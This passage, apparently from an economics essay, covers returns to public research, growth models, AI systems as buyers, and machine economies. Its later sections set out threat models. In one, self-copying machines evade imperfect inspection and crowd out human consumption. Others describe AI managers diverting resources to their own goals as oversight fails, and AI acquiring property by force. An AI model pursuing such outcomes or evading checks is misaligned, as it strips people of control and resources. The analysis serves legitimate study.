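Akcigit and colleagues estimated the model with data on French firms from 2000 to 2006. Firms active in more industries spent relatively more on basic research, as Nelson's argument predicts, and the researchers used the strength of this pattern to infer how far discoveries spread between industries. They also used patent citations to help measure the size of the improvements. They found that 68 percent of the spillovers between industries from basic research bring no benefit to the firm that paid for it.

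The model can then compare subsidies. The welfare gains in this table are equivalent to a permanent percentage increase in everyone's consumption.

| Policy | Subsidy for basic research | Subsidy for applied research | Annual growth | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 10% | 10% | 1.35% | – |
| Best single rate | 30% | 30% | 1.68% | 0.6% |
| Best separate rates | 49% | 11% | 1.71% | 2.8% |
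| Planner assigns all researchers | – | – | 1.88% | 4.6% |

A single subsidy rate does little good because it adds to applied research, which the economy already has too much of. The planner raises the share of workers in research only from 14 to 17 percent, but raises basic research's share of all research labour from 7 to 40 percent. Firms could label applied work as basic to get the higher subsidy, but most of the gain from separate rates remains as long as they mislabel less than about half of their applied work.

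The recommendation depends heavily on including basic research. When Akcigit and colleagues re-estimate the model without it, the best policy is a tax of about 4 percent on research.

The best level of funding for public laboratories also depends on how quickly firms can use public results. With a single subsidy rate for firms, it is roughly 0.7 percent of GDP, compared with an actual 0.5 percent. If firms could put academic discoveries into products immediately, it would be 3.2 percent.

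The model also implies a limit to what free discoveries can do, although Akcigit and colleagues do not calculate it. The share of products that are hot is

$$\frac{\tau}{\tau + \zeta}$$

where $\tau$ is the rate at which basic discoveries reach a product and $\zeta$, about 0.12 a year, is the rate at which hot products go cold. At present, about 7 percent of products are hot. With ten times as many discoveries, 44 percent would be, and with a hundred times as many, 89 percent. Another discovery about a product that is already hot adds nothing. If every product were always hot, the average applied improvement would be 7.9 percent instead of about 5.2 percent. With the same amount of applied research as now, annual growth would rise from 1.35 percent to a little over 2 percent.

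So even an unlimited supply of free basic research would add less than one percentage point to growth, unless firms or AI systems also did more applied research. The exact limit depends on the simplifying assumption that products are either hot or cold. But discoveries probably become less valuable when there are too few people or machines to develop them.

### What publicly funded research has returned

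The return on public research is hard to measure because governments may spend more on it when the economy is doing well, or during a war. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, address this by reviewing every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five US agencies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They selected the changes that did not seem to be responses to the economy and tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each one, using data from 1948 to 2021.

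Their measure is total factor productivity, or TFP, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. It is the statistical counterpart of $Z$. When extra nondefence funding raised the government's stock of research by 1 percent, TFP in the business sector eventually rose by about 0.2 percent. The effect became clear only after eight years or more. Some of the gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that states and cities built in the same period, and without them it is about 0.11 percent.

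The government's research stock is worth about 6 percent of GDP, so increasing it by 1 percent costs 0.06 percent of GDP. That increase adds 0.11 percent to output each year, an annual return of about 180 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens get returns of 140 to 210 percent across their methods. An earlier abstract of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave 150 to 300 percent. If research loses about 16 percent of its value each year, as in the official statistics, and future gains are discounted at 7 percent a year, a dollar spent on research is worth about $7.40. Fieldhouse and Mertens note that the Congressional Budget Office got a similar figure, $7.60, in 2025.

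Estimates for defence research range from negative to positive, and none is statistically reliable. Excluding the space-race years of the late 1950s and early 1960s makes the estimated effect of nondefence research much less certain but doesn't eliminate it.

Jones and Summers take a simpler approach that covers public and private research together. Suppose a country stopped all research for one year and then carried on where it had left off. It would save a year of research spending, which in the United States is about 2.7 percent of GDP. From then on it would be a year behind, and so about 1.8 percent poorer than otherwise. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent loss of 1.8 percent is worth 36 percent of one year's GDP. Dividing the loss by the saving gives the average benefit per dollar of research:

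$$\frac{0.018/0.05}{0.027} \approx 13.3$$

The benefit falls to 8.10 dollars if research takes ten years to pay off, and to 4.90 dollars if it takes 20. Many ideas are useful only once someone builds them into new machines, and counting that investment as part of the cost can bring the benefit down to 4 dollars. Counting the many improvements in health and in the quality of goods that GDP misses would raise it. Jones and Summers consider 5 dollars a conservative estimate.

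Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that we cannot use this method to tell whether government research does better or worse than average. Fieldhouse and Mertens's results suggest that nondefence research does better. One possible reason is that 34% of federal nondefence research spending goes to basic research, compared with 6% of private research spending.

### How much growth comes from research

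Jones and Summers start by attributing all productivity growth to research. The research organisation Epoch AI thinks this greatly overstates research's contribution. Its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* starts from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that private research added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth between 1988 and 2022. Over that period, TFP grew by about 0.8 percent a year and output per hour worked by 1.9 percent.

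The figure of 0.2 points excludes publicly funded research, for which Epoch AI adds another 0.2 points based on the 2023 draft by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Their latest version still supports that addition, since it finds that publicly funded research has contributed just under 0.2 points a year since 1990. Public and private research together then account for half of TFP growth and about a fifth of growth in output per hour.

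A fifth is probably too low, because a more productive economy also builds more capital. In the simple growth model with a capital share of one third, 0.4 points of TFP growth lead to 0.6 points of growth in output per worker, or nearly a third of the 1.9 percent. Epoch AI counts the extra capital as a separate source of growth. It also attributes much of the remaining TFP growth to better management and learning on the job. But Jones and Summers observe that workers often learn on the job after research has produced a new machine or product to learn about. The estimate also has no separate term for foreign research, which US companies can also use.

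Epoch AI concludes that most of the economic value of AI will come from automating ordinary work. By its estimates, a 1 percent increase in all labour raises output about five times as much as a 1 percent increase in research does. The US economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. Those numbers make ordinary work the larger source of total value, but they also suggest that an extra dollar of research labour could be worth up to four times as much as an extra dollar of other labour. (The true ratio is lower, since research needs equipment too.)

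Broad automation could therefore matter more than research even if free research still made a large difference. Epoch AI accepts that a technology that automated all research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. It also notes that companies doing research capture little of the benefit, so they have a reason to use AI for other things. Because of this, which is Arrow's problem again, companies' choices about how to use AI are a poor measure of what research is worth.

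### The next dollar of research

Multiplying the 700 dollars of computing behind the 3-SAT result by the average return of 13.3 would not tell us what the algorithm is worth, because the average combines a few great successes with many failures. A high average can also mislead someone deciding whether to do more research, because additional research may not do as well. Researchers may already have taken the best opportunities, or they may duplicate each other's work.

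The estimates by Fieldhouse and Mertens come from changes in funding, so they measure the return on additional research. But they cover only the kind of increases and cuts that Congress has made in the past, and AI systems might increase the amount of research far more than that.

Jones and Summers calculate the return on an extra dollar from a more general research equation. In the notation used so far, it is

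$$\frac{\dot{Z}}{Z} = \frac{R^{\sigma}}{Z^{\beta}}$$

The new parameter, $\sigma$, measures how well research scales at any one time. If $\sigma$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort. The return on an extra dollar, divided by the average return, is then

$$\frac{\sigma}{1 + (\sigma + \beta - 1)\,g/r}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of productivity and $r$ is the discount rate. Jones and Summers assume that research effort grows by 2 percent a year. To match productivity growth of 1.8 percent, $\sigma$ must then be 0.9 times $\beta$. Romer's version is an exception, because growth in effort would make productivity grow ever faster, which has not happened. The last column below is not in their chapter but follows from the equation.

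| How fast ideas get harder to find ($\beta$) | How well research scales ($\sigma$) | Benefit of an extra dollar | Initial pace of progress with 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Romer) | 1 | $13.30 | 100 times as fast |
| 1 | 0.90 | $9.00 | 63 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | $6.10 | 8 times as fast |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | $3.70 | 3 times as fast |

An extra dollar of research is worth more than it costs in every row. The rows differ much more on the effect of a hundredfold increase in effort, which matters more if research becomes as cheap as compute. Jones and Summers say there is no clear evidence about which value of $\beta$ is right. The evidence for high returns therefore supports doing more research, but it does not show how much a very large increase would achieve.

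### Research that AI systems choose

All of these estimates describe research that people chose to do. Even basic research with no practical goal usually starts from someone's sense of what might be worth knowing. Akcigit and colleagues retell Nelson's story of Wallace Carothers, whose work at the chemical company Du Pont led to nylon. Carothers had no product in mind, but Du Pont expected to be able to use almost any breakthrough in that area of chemistry.

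It may not matter if AI systems choose which research to pursue, because people seem to be bad at predicting which research will pay off. If experts can do little better than chance, replacing them should do little harm. Jones and Summers mention a venture capital firm whose partners' initial scores for start-ups had almost no relation to how those companies later performed. They also point out that satellite navigation relies on general relativity, which nobody developed for that purpose.

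I think this argument is weak. The partners were scoring companies whose founders already believed that customers would want their product. Choosing at random from that group is very different from choosing at random from all the true statements of arithmetic. Akcigit and colleagues similarly assume in their model that every successful basic discovery applies to at least one industry.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, treat scientific productivity as the product of four factors: how well researchers find questions, come up with ideas, design experiments and carry out tests. If AI made the design of experiments ten times as productive but the questions were only a tenth as good, overall productivity would not change. Their model assumes, but does not show, that human judgment will remain important for roughly the next decade. The recent AI results on the Exponential Time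 Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis do not settle whether it will, because people had recognized both questions as important long before any AI system worked on them.

The measured returns also include benefits that AI research might not bring. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that more nondefence funding leads to more doctorates in science and engineering and more people working in research. Some of the productivity gain probably comes from these people, many of whom go on to work for companies, and an AI system that proves a theorem alone does not train any researchers.

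AI systems would probably also study different subjects. Most of the additional nondefence money went to NASA, followed by the NIH, and much of their research needs spacecraft, laboratories or patients. AI systems with only compute would do more mathematics and computer science, and returns on space and medical research are a weak guide to the value of that work. But AI research may cost much less. A result that costs a hundredth as much as it would with human researchers can be worth having even if it is far less useful.

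The model of lost compute from the previous section can show how much relevance is enough. Suppose again that AI systems take 20 percent of all compute for research of their own, and that each unit of it adds a fraction $q$ of what a unit of human-directed research would add to productive knowledge. If $\lambda$ is the share of compute that went to science before, long-run output changes by the factor

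$$0.8 \times \left(\frac{0.8\lambda + 0.2q}{\lambda}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The first 0.8 is the compute left for production. The bracket compares the new research effort with the old. The table uses $\beta = 2$, as before.

| Relevance of AI-chosen research ($q$) | Long-run output if 15% of compute already went to science | Long-run output if 5% did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% lower | 28% lower |
| 25% | 15% lower | 7% higher |
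| 50% | 3% lower | 34% higher |
| 100% | 17% higher | 75% higher |

With $q$ at zero, the loss is 28 percent, as in the previous section. When 15 percent of compute already goes to science, about the share a planner would choose in Restrepo's model, AI-chosen research has to be 57 percent as relevant as human-directed research to make up for the compute it takes. When markets have underfunded science and only 5 percent of compute goes to it, being 19 percent as relevant is enough. The calculation assumes that research scales perfectly ($\sigma = 1$), so crowding would raise both thresholds. People would also have to wait for the benefits, because output falls by 20 percent as soon as the compute is diverted and recovers only as knowledge builds up.

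## The view that AI systems could be the buyers

Most people buy things with their wages. If AI systems did most paid work, wages could shrink to a small share of total income, and it is unclear who would buy everything the AI systems could make. Output might fall for lack of buyers, or AI systems might become buyers themselves. If they did, research that only AI systems want would have a buyer, and a growth model would have to include it as consumption or investment, even if it never helped a person or raised productivity.

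### Who buys the output

In early 2026, an essay from the research firm Citrini gave the worry a popular name, "Ghost GDP", defined as output that appears in the national accounts "but never circulates through the real economy" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Taken literally, this makes little sense, because every dollar someone spends on output is income for a worker, an owner or a government. Another Fortune article (2026) objects that the argument assumes the lost wages disappear from the economy for good.

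In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works out a version in which the output never gets made. He starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend all their wages, while each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income. The owners still want 200 items a day in total, so the island produces 200, although its machines could produce 10,000.

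The full model rests on how much of each extra dollar people spend. Workers spend 90 cents and owners 20 cents. There is also some baseline spending, $\kappa_0$, that does not depend on income. If $m$ is the average share of an extra dollar that people spend, and firms make only what people buy, output is

$$Y = \frac{\kappa_0}{1-m}$$

Before advanced AI, workers receive 60 percent of income, so $m$ is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. With baseline spending of 38, output is $38/0.38 = 100$. AI then cuts labour's share to 5 percent, and $m$ falls to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people are close to satiation, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output falls to $40/0.765$, or about 52.

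This version leaves out investment. Owners who don't spend their money might lend it to firms that build things, which would also create demand. In a version where Imas adds investment equal to 15 percent of output, output falls to about 37. Keeping output at 100 would require investment of more than 50 percent, and firms that expect few customers have little reason to build that much. Lower interest rates might persuade them, but there is a limit to how far rates can fall.

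Imas doubts any of this will happen. He expects labour's share to fall more slowly and less far, because some work needs physical presence or trust. People also keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and international travel, and owners could invest in producing those things. Governments would probably step in before output shrank, for example with a fund that gave everyone a stake in the country's capital. He still thinks weak demand could hold growth back.

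The fall in output he calculates is large, but it depends almost entirely on how much more people want when goods get cheaper. If cheaper goods doubled baseline spending instead of raising it by 5 percent, output would stay near 100 even with labour's share at 5 percent. With the 5 percent rise, output would fall as soon as labour's share dropped below 57 percent. As in the case of compute with no human use, the evidence on how demand responds mostly shows people switching to new goods.

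AI systems with money could fill the gap. Suppose they controlled 40 percent of all income in Imas's example, taken from the owners' share, and spent all of it on computing for their own research. The average share spent, $m$, would be 0.555, and output would be about 90 instead of 52. Their research would account for 36 of that. People would consume 54, hardly more than before. GDP would recover most of its loss, and almost all of the recovery would be research that nobody but the AI systems had asked for. (The example assumes that machines are standing idle. In an economy already at full capacity, AI purchases would leave less for people.)

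### Humans and machines in one equation

Korinek rejected the premise of the puzzle in a 2018 talk on artificially intelligent agents, calling it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods".

Korinek's model treats both people and machines as entities that absorb resources and supply work. Textbook models explain people's behavior by their preferences and machines' behavior by technology, but Korinek points out that the two descriptions have the same form. He writes in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business) that people consume food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same".

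Everything the economy makes then goes to one group or the other:

$$X^h + X^m = Y = F(A^h L^h,\; A^m L^m,\; T)$$

Humans absorb $X^h$ and machines absorb $X^m$. $L^h$ and $L^m$ are the amounts of human and machine labour, $A^h$ and $A^m$ are their productivities, and $T$ is something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Each population grows if its members absorb more than they need to maintain themselves, and shrinks if they absorb less.

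In an example with invented numbers, output is the square root of total labour, with land fixed at 1, so landowners receive half of all income. A person and a machine each need 0.1 units of output a year for upkeep, but a machine does the work of six people. The table shows where the two populations settle.

| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Absorbed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
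| People (no machines exist) | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| People | 180 | 120 | 30 | 18 |
| Half each | 129 | 331 | 46 | 13 |
| Machines | 0 | 600 | 60 | 0 |

Machines benefit people as long as people own the land. The human population rises from 100 to 180, and people consume 18 units instead of 10. But only 3 of the 18 come from wages, and the other 15 come from rent. A person living on wages alone would earn about a sixth of what they need to survive. As machines acquire land, output keeps rising while people's share of it falls. Output is highest in the last row of the table, where no people are left, so that economy is the best by the usual measure of growth.

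In the second row, machines get exactly their upkeep. Korinek notes that this is consistent with both humans owning everything, including the machines, and the machines being "emancipated but broke". Giving AI systems legal freedom would therefore change little unless they also acquired property. They might start out with some, or build it up by being more productive or more patient than people. Korinek adds that they could get resources outside the market, through superior intelligence or by force, and gives computer viruses as an example.

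The model implies that if machine productivity keeps growing, human labour loses its value and the human population tends to zero, with three exceptions. People survive if AI systems never get property rights, if AI systems have no use for the scarce resources that human goods require, or if AI systems need something that takes human labour to make.

The bleakness comes partly from Thomas Malthus's idea that populations grow until everyone is at subsistence, which doesn't describe rich countries today well. In the second row, 100 people who had only enough children to replace themselves would be richer rather than more numerous. But changing this assumption would not save people who owned no land, because their wages would still be below the cost of survival.

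### An economy that reinvests everything

John von Neumann's model of an expanding economy has no final customers. Each available process turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others, and everything produced in one period can become an input in the next. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that the problem is to find the largest constant factor by which the economy can grow each period. The economy expands if this factor is above 1 and contracts if it is below 1. Having more technologies available should raise the factor, and having to produce more kinds of goods should lower it.

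Scott Alexander describes a tiny economy of this kind in the blog post *Ascended Economy?*. One company uses robots to mine steel, another uses steel to build mining robots, and they can keep trading with each other even if nobody else wants either product. Suppose a robot mines 1.5 tonnes of steel in a year before it wears out, and a tonne of steel makes 0.96 robots. If the companies start with 100 robots and 125 tonnes of steel, a year later they have 120 robots and 150 tonnes. Both stocks have grown by 20% without anyone consuming anything.

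If AI systems in such an economy use 5 percent of output for research that never improves the mining or the robots, inputs worth 100 still produce 120, but 6 goes to the research and 114 is left for the next year. The growth factor falls from 1.20 to 1.14. The research is the machine economy's consumption because it uses up output that could have gone into further growth, and because whoever directs the economy wants it for its own sake.

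After 20 years, the economy without the research is 38 times its original size, and the one with it is 14 times its original size. As in the earlier example of an economy that builds its own compute, diverting output to research lowers the growth rate itself. If research takes more than a sixth of output, the economy shrinks.

Research that feeds back into production is investment. To offset the 5 percent it takes, it would have to raise output from 1.20 to at least 1.263 times inputs. For years, a statistician watching the economy from outside might not be able to distinguish it from research that does not feed back.

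In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek suggests estimating future growth by asking how long robots and server farms would need to double themselves. They would take 3.8 years at an annual growth factor of 1.20 and 5.3 years at 1.14. An economy could reach such self-supporting growth while people still had jobs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which automation can finance its own expansion, and treats this as separate from whether machines can do all the work or people still do some of it.

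### Why a machine economy might do little research

An AI system that wanted as much pure research as possible would have a reason to put it off. In the example, spending 5 percent a year buys research worth 546 over the first 20 years, starting from inputs worth 100. If the economy instead reinvested everything for 20 years and then spent 546 on research all at once, it would still have inputs worth nearly 3,300, compared with under 1,400 if it spent 5 percent a year. An economy whose only goal was mathematical research could therefore spend a long time making steel and robots first. This resembles a family of results called turnpike theorems, which show that, even in models where people value consumption, the best path stays close to von Neumann's path of fastest expansion for much of the way.

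Competition pushes in the same direction, and may do so indefinitely. If two groups of machines start out equal and only one spends 5 percent of its output on research with no practical use, after a century that group is 0.6 percent of the size of the other. The same pressure exists in Korinek's model, where such research adds to what a machine needs to absorb without helping it earn more. AI systems could still buy research for themselves, but if they compete for resources and the fastest-growing ones win, those that bought it would become a negligible part of the economy.

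This argument has limits. A single AI system, or a group that had agreed not to compete, could spend as it liked. Secure property rights would also protect a group that values research, since a smaller share of a growing economy can still pay for a lot of mathematics. And not all people reinvest everything they earn, even though those who do end up richer.

### AI that makes more AI

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model in which competition among machines leads to an economy where all activity is AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The model comes from *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024).

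The model economy makes output from hardware and electricity. Output can become consumption goods or new hardware, and hardware lasts for one round of production. People own the firms and the electricity, and decide how much electricity each machine gets, but each machine's software decides how to use the output. It first makes a fixed number of copies of the machine, including the software, and turns the rest into goods for people.

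For instance, suppose there is one unit of electricity and $H$ machines produce $4H/(1+H)$ units of output. One machine produces 2 units. One unit is used to replace the machine and the other goes to people, which is the most people can get. Three machines produce 3 units, but replacing them takes all 3, leaving none for people.

Then an error in the software creates a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself instead of 1. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for such machines. Firms then give these machines less electricity, and they die out. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, the faulty ones spread, and so do later ones that copy themselves even more, until machines produce nothing but machines. At that point the market price of machines and electricity is zero. The economy makes 3 units instead of 2, but the people who own all of it have nothing to consume.

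Ely and Szentes focus on the case between these two, in which buyers see an inexact reading of how many copies the seller's machine made. They prove that the only stable outcome is again the one with no human consumption, no matter how accurate the readings are. Suppose readings can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and larger errors are steadily rarer. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then gives a reading higher than a normal machine could produce only 0.5 percent of the time. Even if buyers scrap all its copies whenever this happens, the number of its descendants grows by about 0.5 percent per generation.

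The proof leaves out how long the takeover takes. At 0.5 percent per generation, the faulty machines take about 140 generations to double relative to the normal ones. If the largest possible error in the readings were 0.01, even the fastest-spreading faulty machines would take about 14,000 generations. People would have time to notice that they were getting poorer and respond, and in the model they still control the electricity. But they never use this control to stop the decline, because each owner sells electricity at the going price.

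The result also depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, then 5 percent of the time the machine that makes 1.01 copies would give a reading that no normal machine could. It would die out if buyers scrapped its copies whenever that happened. The model also assumes that buyers pay the same price for any machine whose reading a normal machine could have produced, even if the reading is suspiciously high. These assumptions weaken the claim that any imperfection leads to disaster, though it seems plausible that small faults that help machines multiply are hard to eliminate.

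This outcome does not require research. A machine that devoted part of its output to proving theorems would make fewer copies of itself, as would one that made goods for people.

### Absorbing resources and wanting things

In Ely and Szentes's model, each machine has a number that sets how much it copies, and together the machines absorb the economy's entire output, though they do not want anything. Korinek accepts this, stating that "absorbing resources does not require consciousness" and arguing in the same talk that an economy run by and for machines is possible. Whether such an economy has buyers in the sense a growth model needs is a separate question.

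Korinek's example of horses is a good test of this view. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) describes horses and people as two kinds of entity that lived in symbiosis for centuries. Horses ate a great deal of hay and oats, but farmers decided how much, according to how much ploughing and hauling they wanted done. Horses had no money of their own and directed no spending, so when tractors replaced them, the demand for oats fell with the horse population.

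The same distinction matters when Korinek recasts the US accounts for 2018. Korinek relabels consumption, 68 percent of GDP, as human absorption and investment, 18 percent, as machine absorption. Government spending, 17 percent, is shared between the two. (The total exceeds 100 percent because Americans imported more than they exported.) Korinek warns that the figure for machines is much too low, since most of what they absorb counts as intermediate spending. AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey's later measure of AI output, tries to fill this gap. The investment figure also includes new houses, which are for people. Even a perfect figure would measure only how much machines use. In 2018, firms bought nearly all of those machines because they expected human customers to pay for the results.

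A better test of whether an AI system is a buyer is whether spending would change if the system's goals changed but people's wants did not. If a data centre's software came to prefer topology to number theory, the data centre would still spend the same amount on electricity to serve customers, so that spending does not reflect the software's own demand. If an AI system managed a fund and could spend the returns on any mathematics it liked, the same change in preference would move money from number theory to topology. For the purposes of a growth model, that system would be a buyer whether or not it was conscious.

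Such a buyer needs reasonably stable goals. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models choose among options much as textbook consumers would, but they also report later work that questions whether the models' preferences are stable. A modeller can write down a demand curve for an AI system only if it reliably prefers the same kind of research however someone words the request.

AI systems might also influence demand without owning anything. People are beginning to let AI agents shop for them, and an agent that buys what its user wants adds nothing new to demand. If the agents make random mistakes, the mistakes largely cancel out across many users. Hadfield and Koh point out that mistakes don't cancel out if all the agents lean the same way. Prices then stop reflecting what people want. For instance, agents that consistently chose suppliers with large research programmes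 would raise spending on research, but the accounts would record only people buying ordinary goods.

Whether to count such spending is partly a question of values. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) argues that a fully automated economy should provide what people want, as shown by what they buy, and proposes to judge it by human consumption alone. Research for AI systems would then count as a cost. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about whether AI could make growth much faster, makes the descriptive point that if AI systems can own property and decide what to consume, gross world product would reflect their preferences as well as ours. The two positions are compatible, because an economist could measure all spending in one total and still think that only the human part is worth anything.

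### Who owns the machines

People and their institutions own the machines for now, and *Ascended Economy?* gives an argument that this will keep the economy serving human wants. The first companies had to sell to people. Later companies could sell to those companies, and so on, but each chain of sales began with a human customer. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop like the one between steel and robots, so such loops should form only by accident. Alexander also expects people to remain the "stockholders of last resort", since they had to invest in the first company.

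Alexander sees two ways around his own argument. One is that a chain of companies may drift from its purpose. With a hundred companies between a mine and the final customer, each serving the next one's needs only 99 percent as well as it should, the mine serves the customer about 37 percent as well as it should. The calculation assumes that errors build up and no one along the chain corrects them, but competition would correct many of them, since a company that supplies the wrong thing usually loses business.

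The other way is for someone to create an AI buyer on purpose. Alexander imagines a rich philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support research in mathematics. If the charity holds 0.1 percent of the world's money, it has 0.1 percent of the influence on what the economy does, and the rest of the economy still serves people. Of the examples in the sources on machine economies, this is the clearest case of an AI system buying research, and it requires only an endowment.

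Its share might not stay that small. A charity that reinvested most of its income could grow faster than the fortunes of people who spend theirs. With a growth advantage of 3 percent a year, it would own half of all wealth after about 230 years, and with 10 percent, after about 70. Korinek's remark that patient AI systems could accumulate resources applies here. The problem of delay also applies, since the charity grows this fast only while it puts off most of the mathematics.

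Ownership may also matter little if owners stop making decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy serves people mainly because it depends on their work and spending. US consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and workers receive about 60 percent of income. If AI systems replaced workers, people would have less to spend. Competition would also push firms to let AI systems make decisions about investment and suppliers, because a firm whose people checked every decision would be slower than its rivals. Korinek had earlier compared AI agents to large technology companies, which accumulate wealth while their shareholders have little control.

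Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose most of their influence. Almost all economic activity could become "human-incomprehensible calculations directed toward human-irrelevant goals". This description fits non-market research on a very large scale. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. The fixed resource $T$ in Korinek's equation has the same effect.

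The argument is stronger on why firms would delegate to AI systems than on why those systems would then spend money on their own goals. Owners who delegate usually still want a return. A firm whose AI manager spent the profits on its own calculations would easily lose out to a rival whose manager did not, unless regulators, owners and competitors had all lost the ability to tell the difference. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of oversight to fail because AI work would be too fast and complex for people to follow. Their conclusion depends more on this failure of oversight than on the fall in wages.

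People could also keep everything they own and still end up with a small share of the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a "dual" economy in which AI systems manage the proceeds of their own work, respect human property, and build up capital alongside people. The human share gradually vanishes because the AI side grows faster, and AI systems capture all the gains from faster growth. If the two sides start out the same size, and the human side grows by 3 percent a year while the AI side grows by 14 percent, then after 50 years people are more than four times as rich but have only 0.6 percent of the economy.

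That outcome assumes that someone keeps enforcing the property rights of the 0.6 percent. A claim to a house or a share in a company is an entry in a register, and it has value because courts and police will enforce it. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI systems, and relied on them to keep the registers and run the courts, would need its human citizens less than any government has before. In the invented example of people sharing an economy with machines, most of what people absorb is rent, and they own the land only as long as others accept their claim to it.

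## The view that AI systems and humans could stop trading

If AI systems and humans disengaged, they would trade little or nothing with each other, so the output of the human economy might hardly change however much research the AI systems did.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify economies of AI agents partly by whether their boundary with the human economy is permeable. They expect current trends to lead to a vast and highly permeable agent economy, so disengagement would require the boundary to close later. This could happen if people withdrew from the AI economy, or if AI systems turned to activity that people neither buy nor supply.

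### A zone without AGI

Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI because workers could withdraw from the AGI economy. Suppose 1,000 workers each earned 100 dollars a day before AGI and used no compute, so wages made up all output. After AGI arrives, ten of them, with a representative mix of skills, move to a zone without it and work as they did before. Under constant returns to scale, a hundredth of the workforce produces a hundredth of the old output, or 1,000 dollars a day.

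The rest of the economy loses what these ten people were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If the average wage had dropped to 90 dollars, the loss would be 900 dollars, and the move would raise total output by 100 dollars. But output in a competitive market is already as high as it can be, so no move can raise it. The average wage therefore cannot be below 100 dollars.

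This works even if nobody lives in the zone. If wages dropped to 90 dollars a day, an employer could hire people to work in the old way and make 10 dollars a day on each, and competition between such employers would push wages back up. But the guarantee covers only the average wage, because the group has to contain every skill in the right proportion, so translators could lose a great deal while electricians gained.

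The starting point is also an economy with no automation. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain in the same way from going from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

People in the zone would also need tools and buildings, as they do today. Suppose a worker with 100,000 dollars of equipment produces 60,000 dollars a year. If capital earns 5 percent elsewhere, the equipment costs 5,000 dollars a year and leaves 55,000 for the worker. If capital can earn 30 percent by running robots, the same equipment costs 30,000 dollars and leaves only 30,000. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, describes how owners move capital out of uses that help workers when it becomes very productive on its own, so that wages can fall even under constant returns.

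Cheaper equipment has the opposite effect. If its price fell to a sixth, it would again cost the worker 5,000 dollars a year. This fits an earlier result in *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) that new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods.

### Competition for land and energy

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other finite resources, because a zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. In an invented example, output is the square root of labour times land, and there are 100 units of land. AGI then adds 300 machines that each do the work of one person.

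| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wage per worker (100 workers) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Total wages | 50 | 25 |
| Total rent for land | 50 | 100 |
| Income of the machines' owners | 0 | 75 |

Ten people with 10 units of land could still produce 10 units of output in a zone. But the rent on that land has risen from 5 to 10, so the landlord would take everything they made.

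Restrepo has two replies. The first is that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. In the example, usable land would have to quadruple to bring wages back to 0.50. The second is that people own land as well as labour, and that wages and rent together would still rise. In the table, their total rises from 100 before AGI to 125 after it.

That second reply is correct for people as a group, but it doesn't help a tenant much, because a tenant's income has halved. It also depends on people keeping the land. If they sold more than a quarter of it to AI systems and spent the proceeds, their income from wages and rent would fall below 100.

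Land matters much less in a modern economy than in this example. Trammell notes that natural resources receive only a small share of output today. If the share is 5 percent and stays there, a hundredfold increase in labour lowers wages by about 21 percent, and a 26 percent rise in productivity offsets the loss. The danger to wages grows if resources become harder to replace and their share rises.

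Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that rising productivity cannot offset scarcity forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding AI workers to the same land lowers wages, which can fall below what a human needs to eat if machines need less. The article puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These estimates are guesses and cover only wages; people could still live on dividends or public support.

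### AI systems that turn to other things

AI systems might also lose interest in people. They seem able to trade with each other without people. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which agents with limited energy produced and exchanged resources without being given economic instructions.

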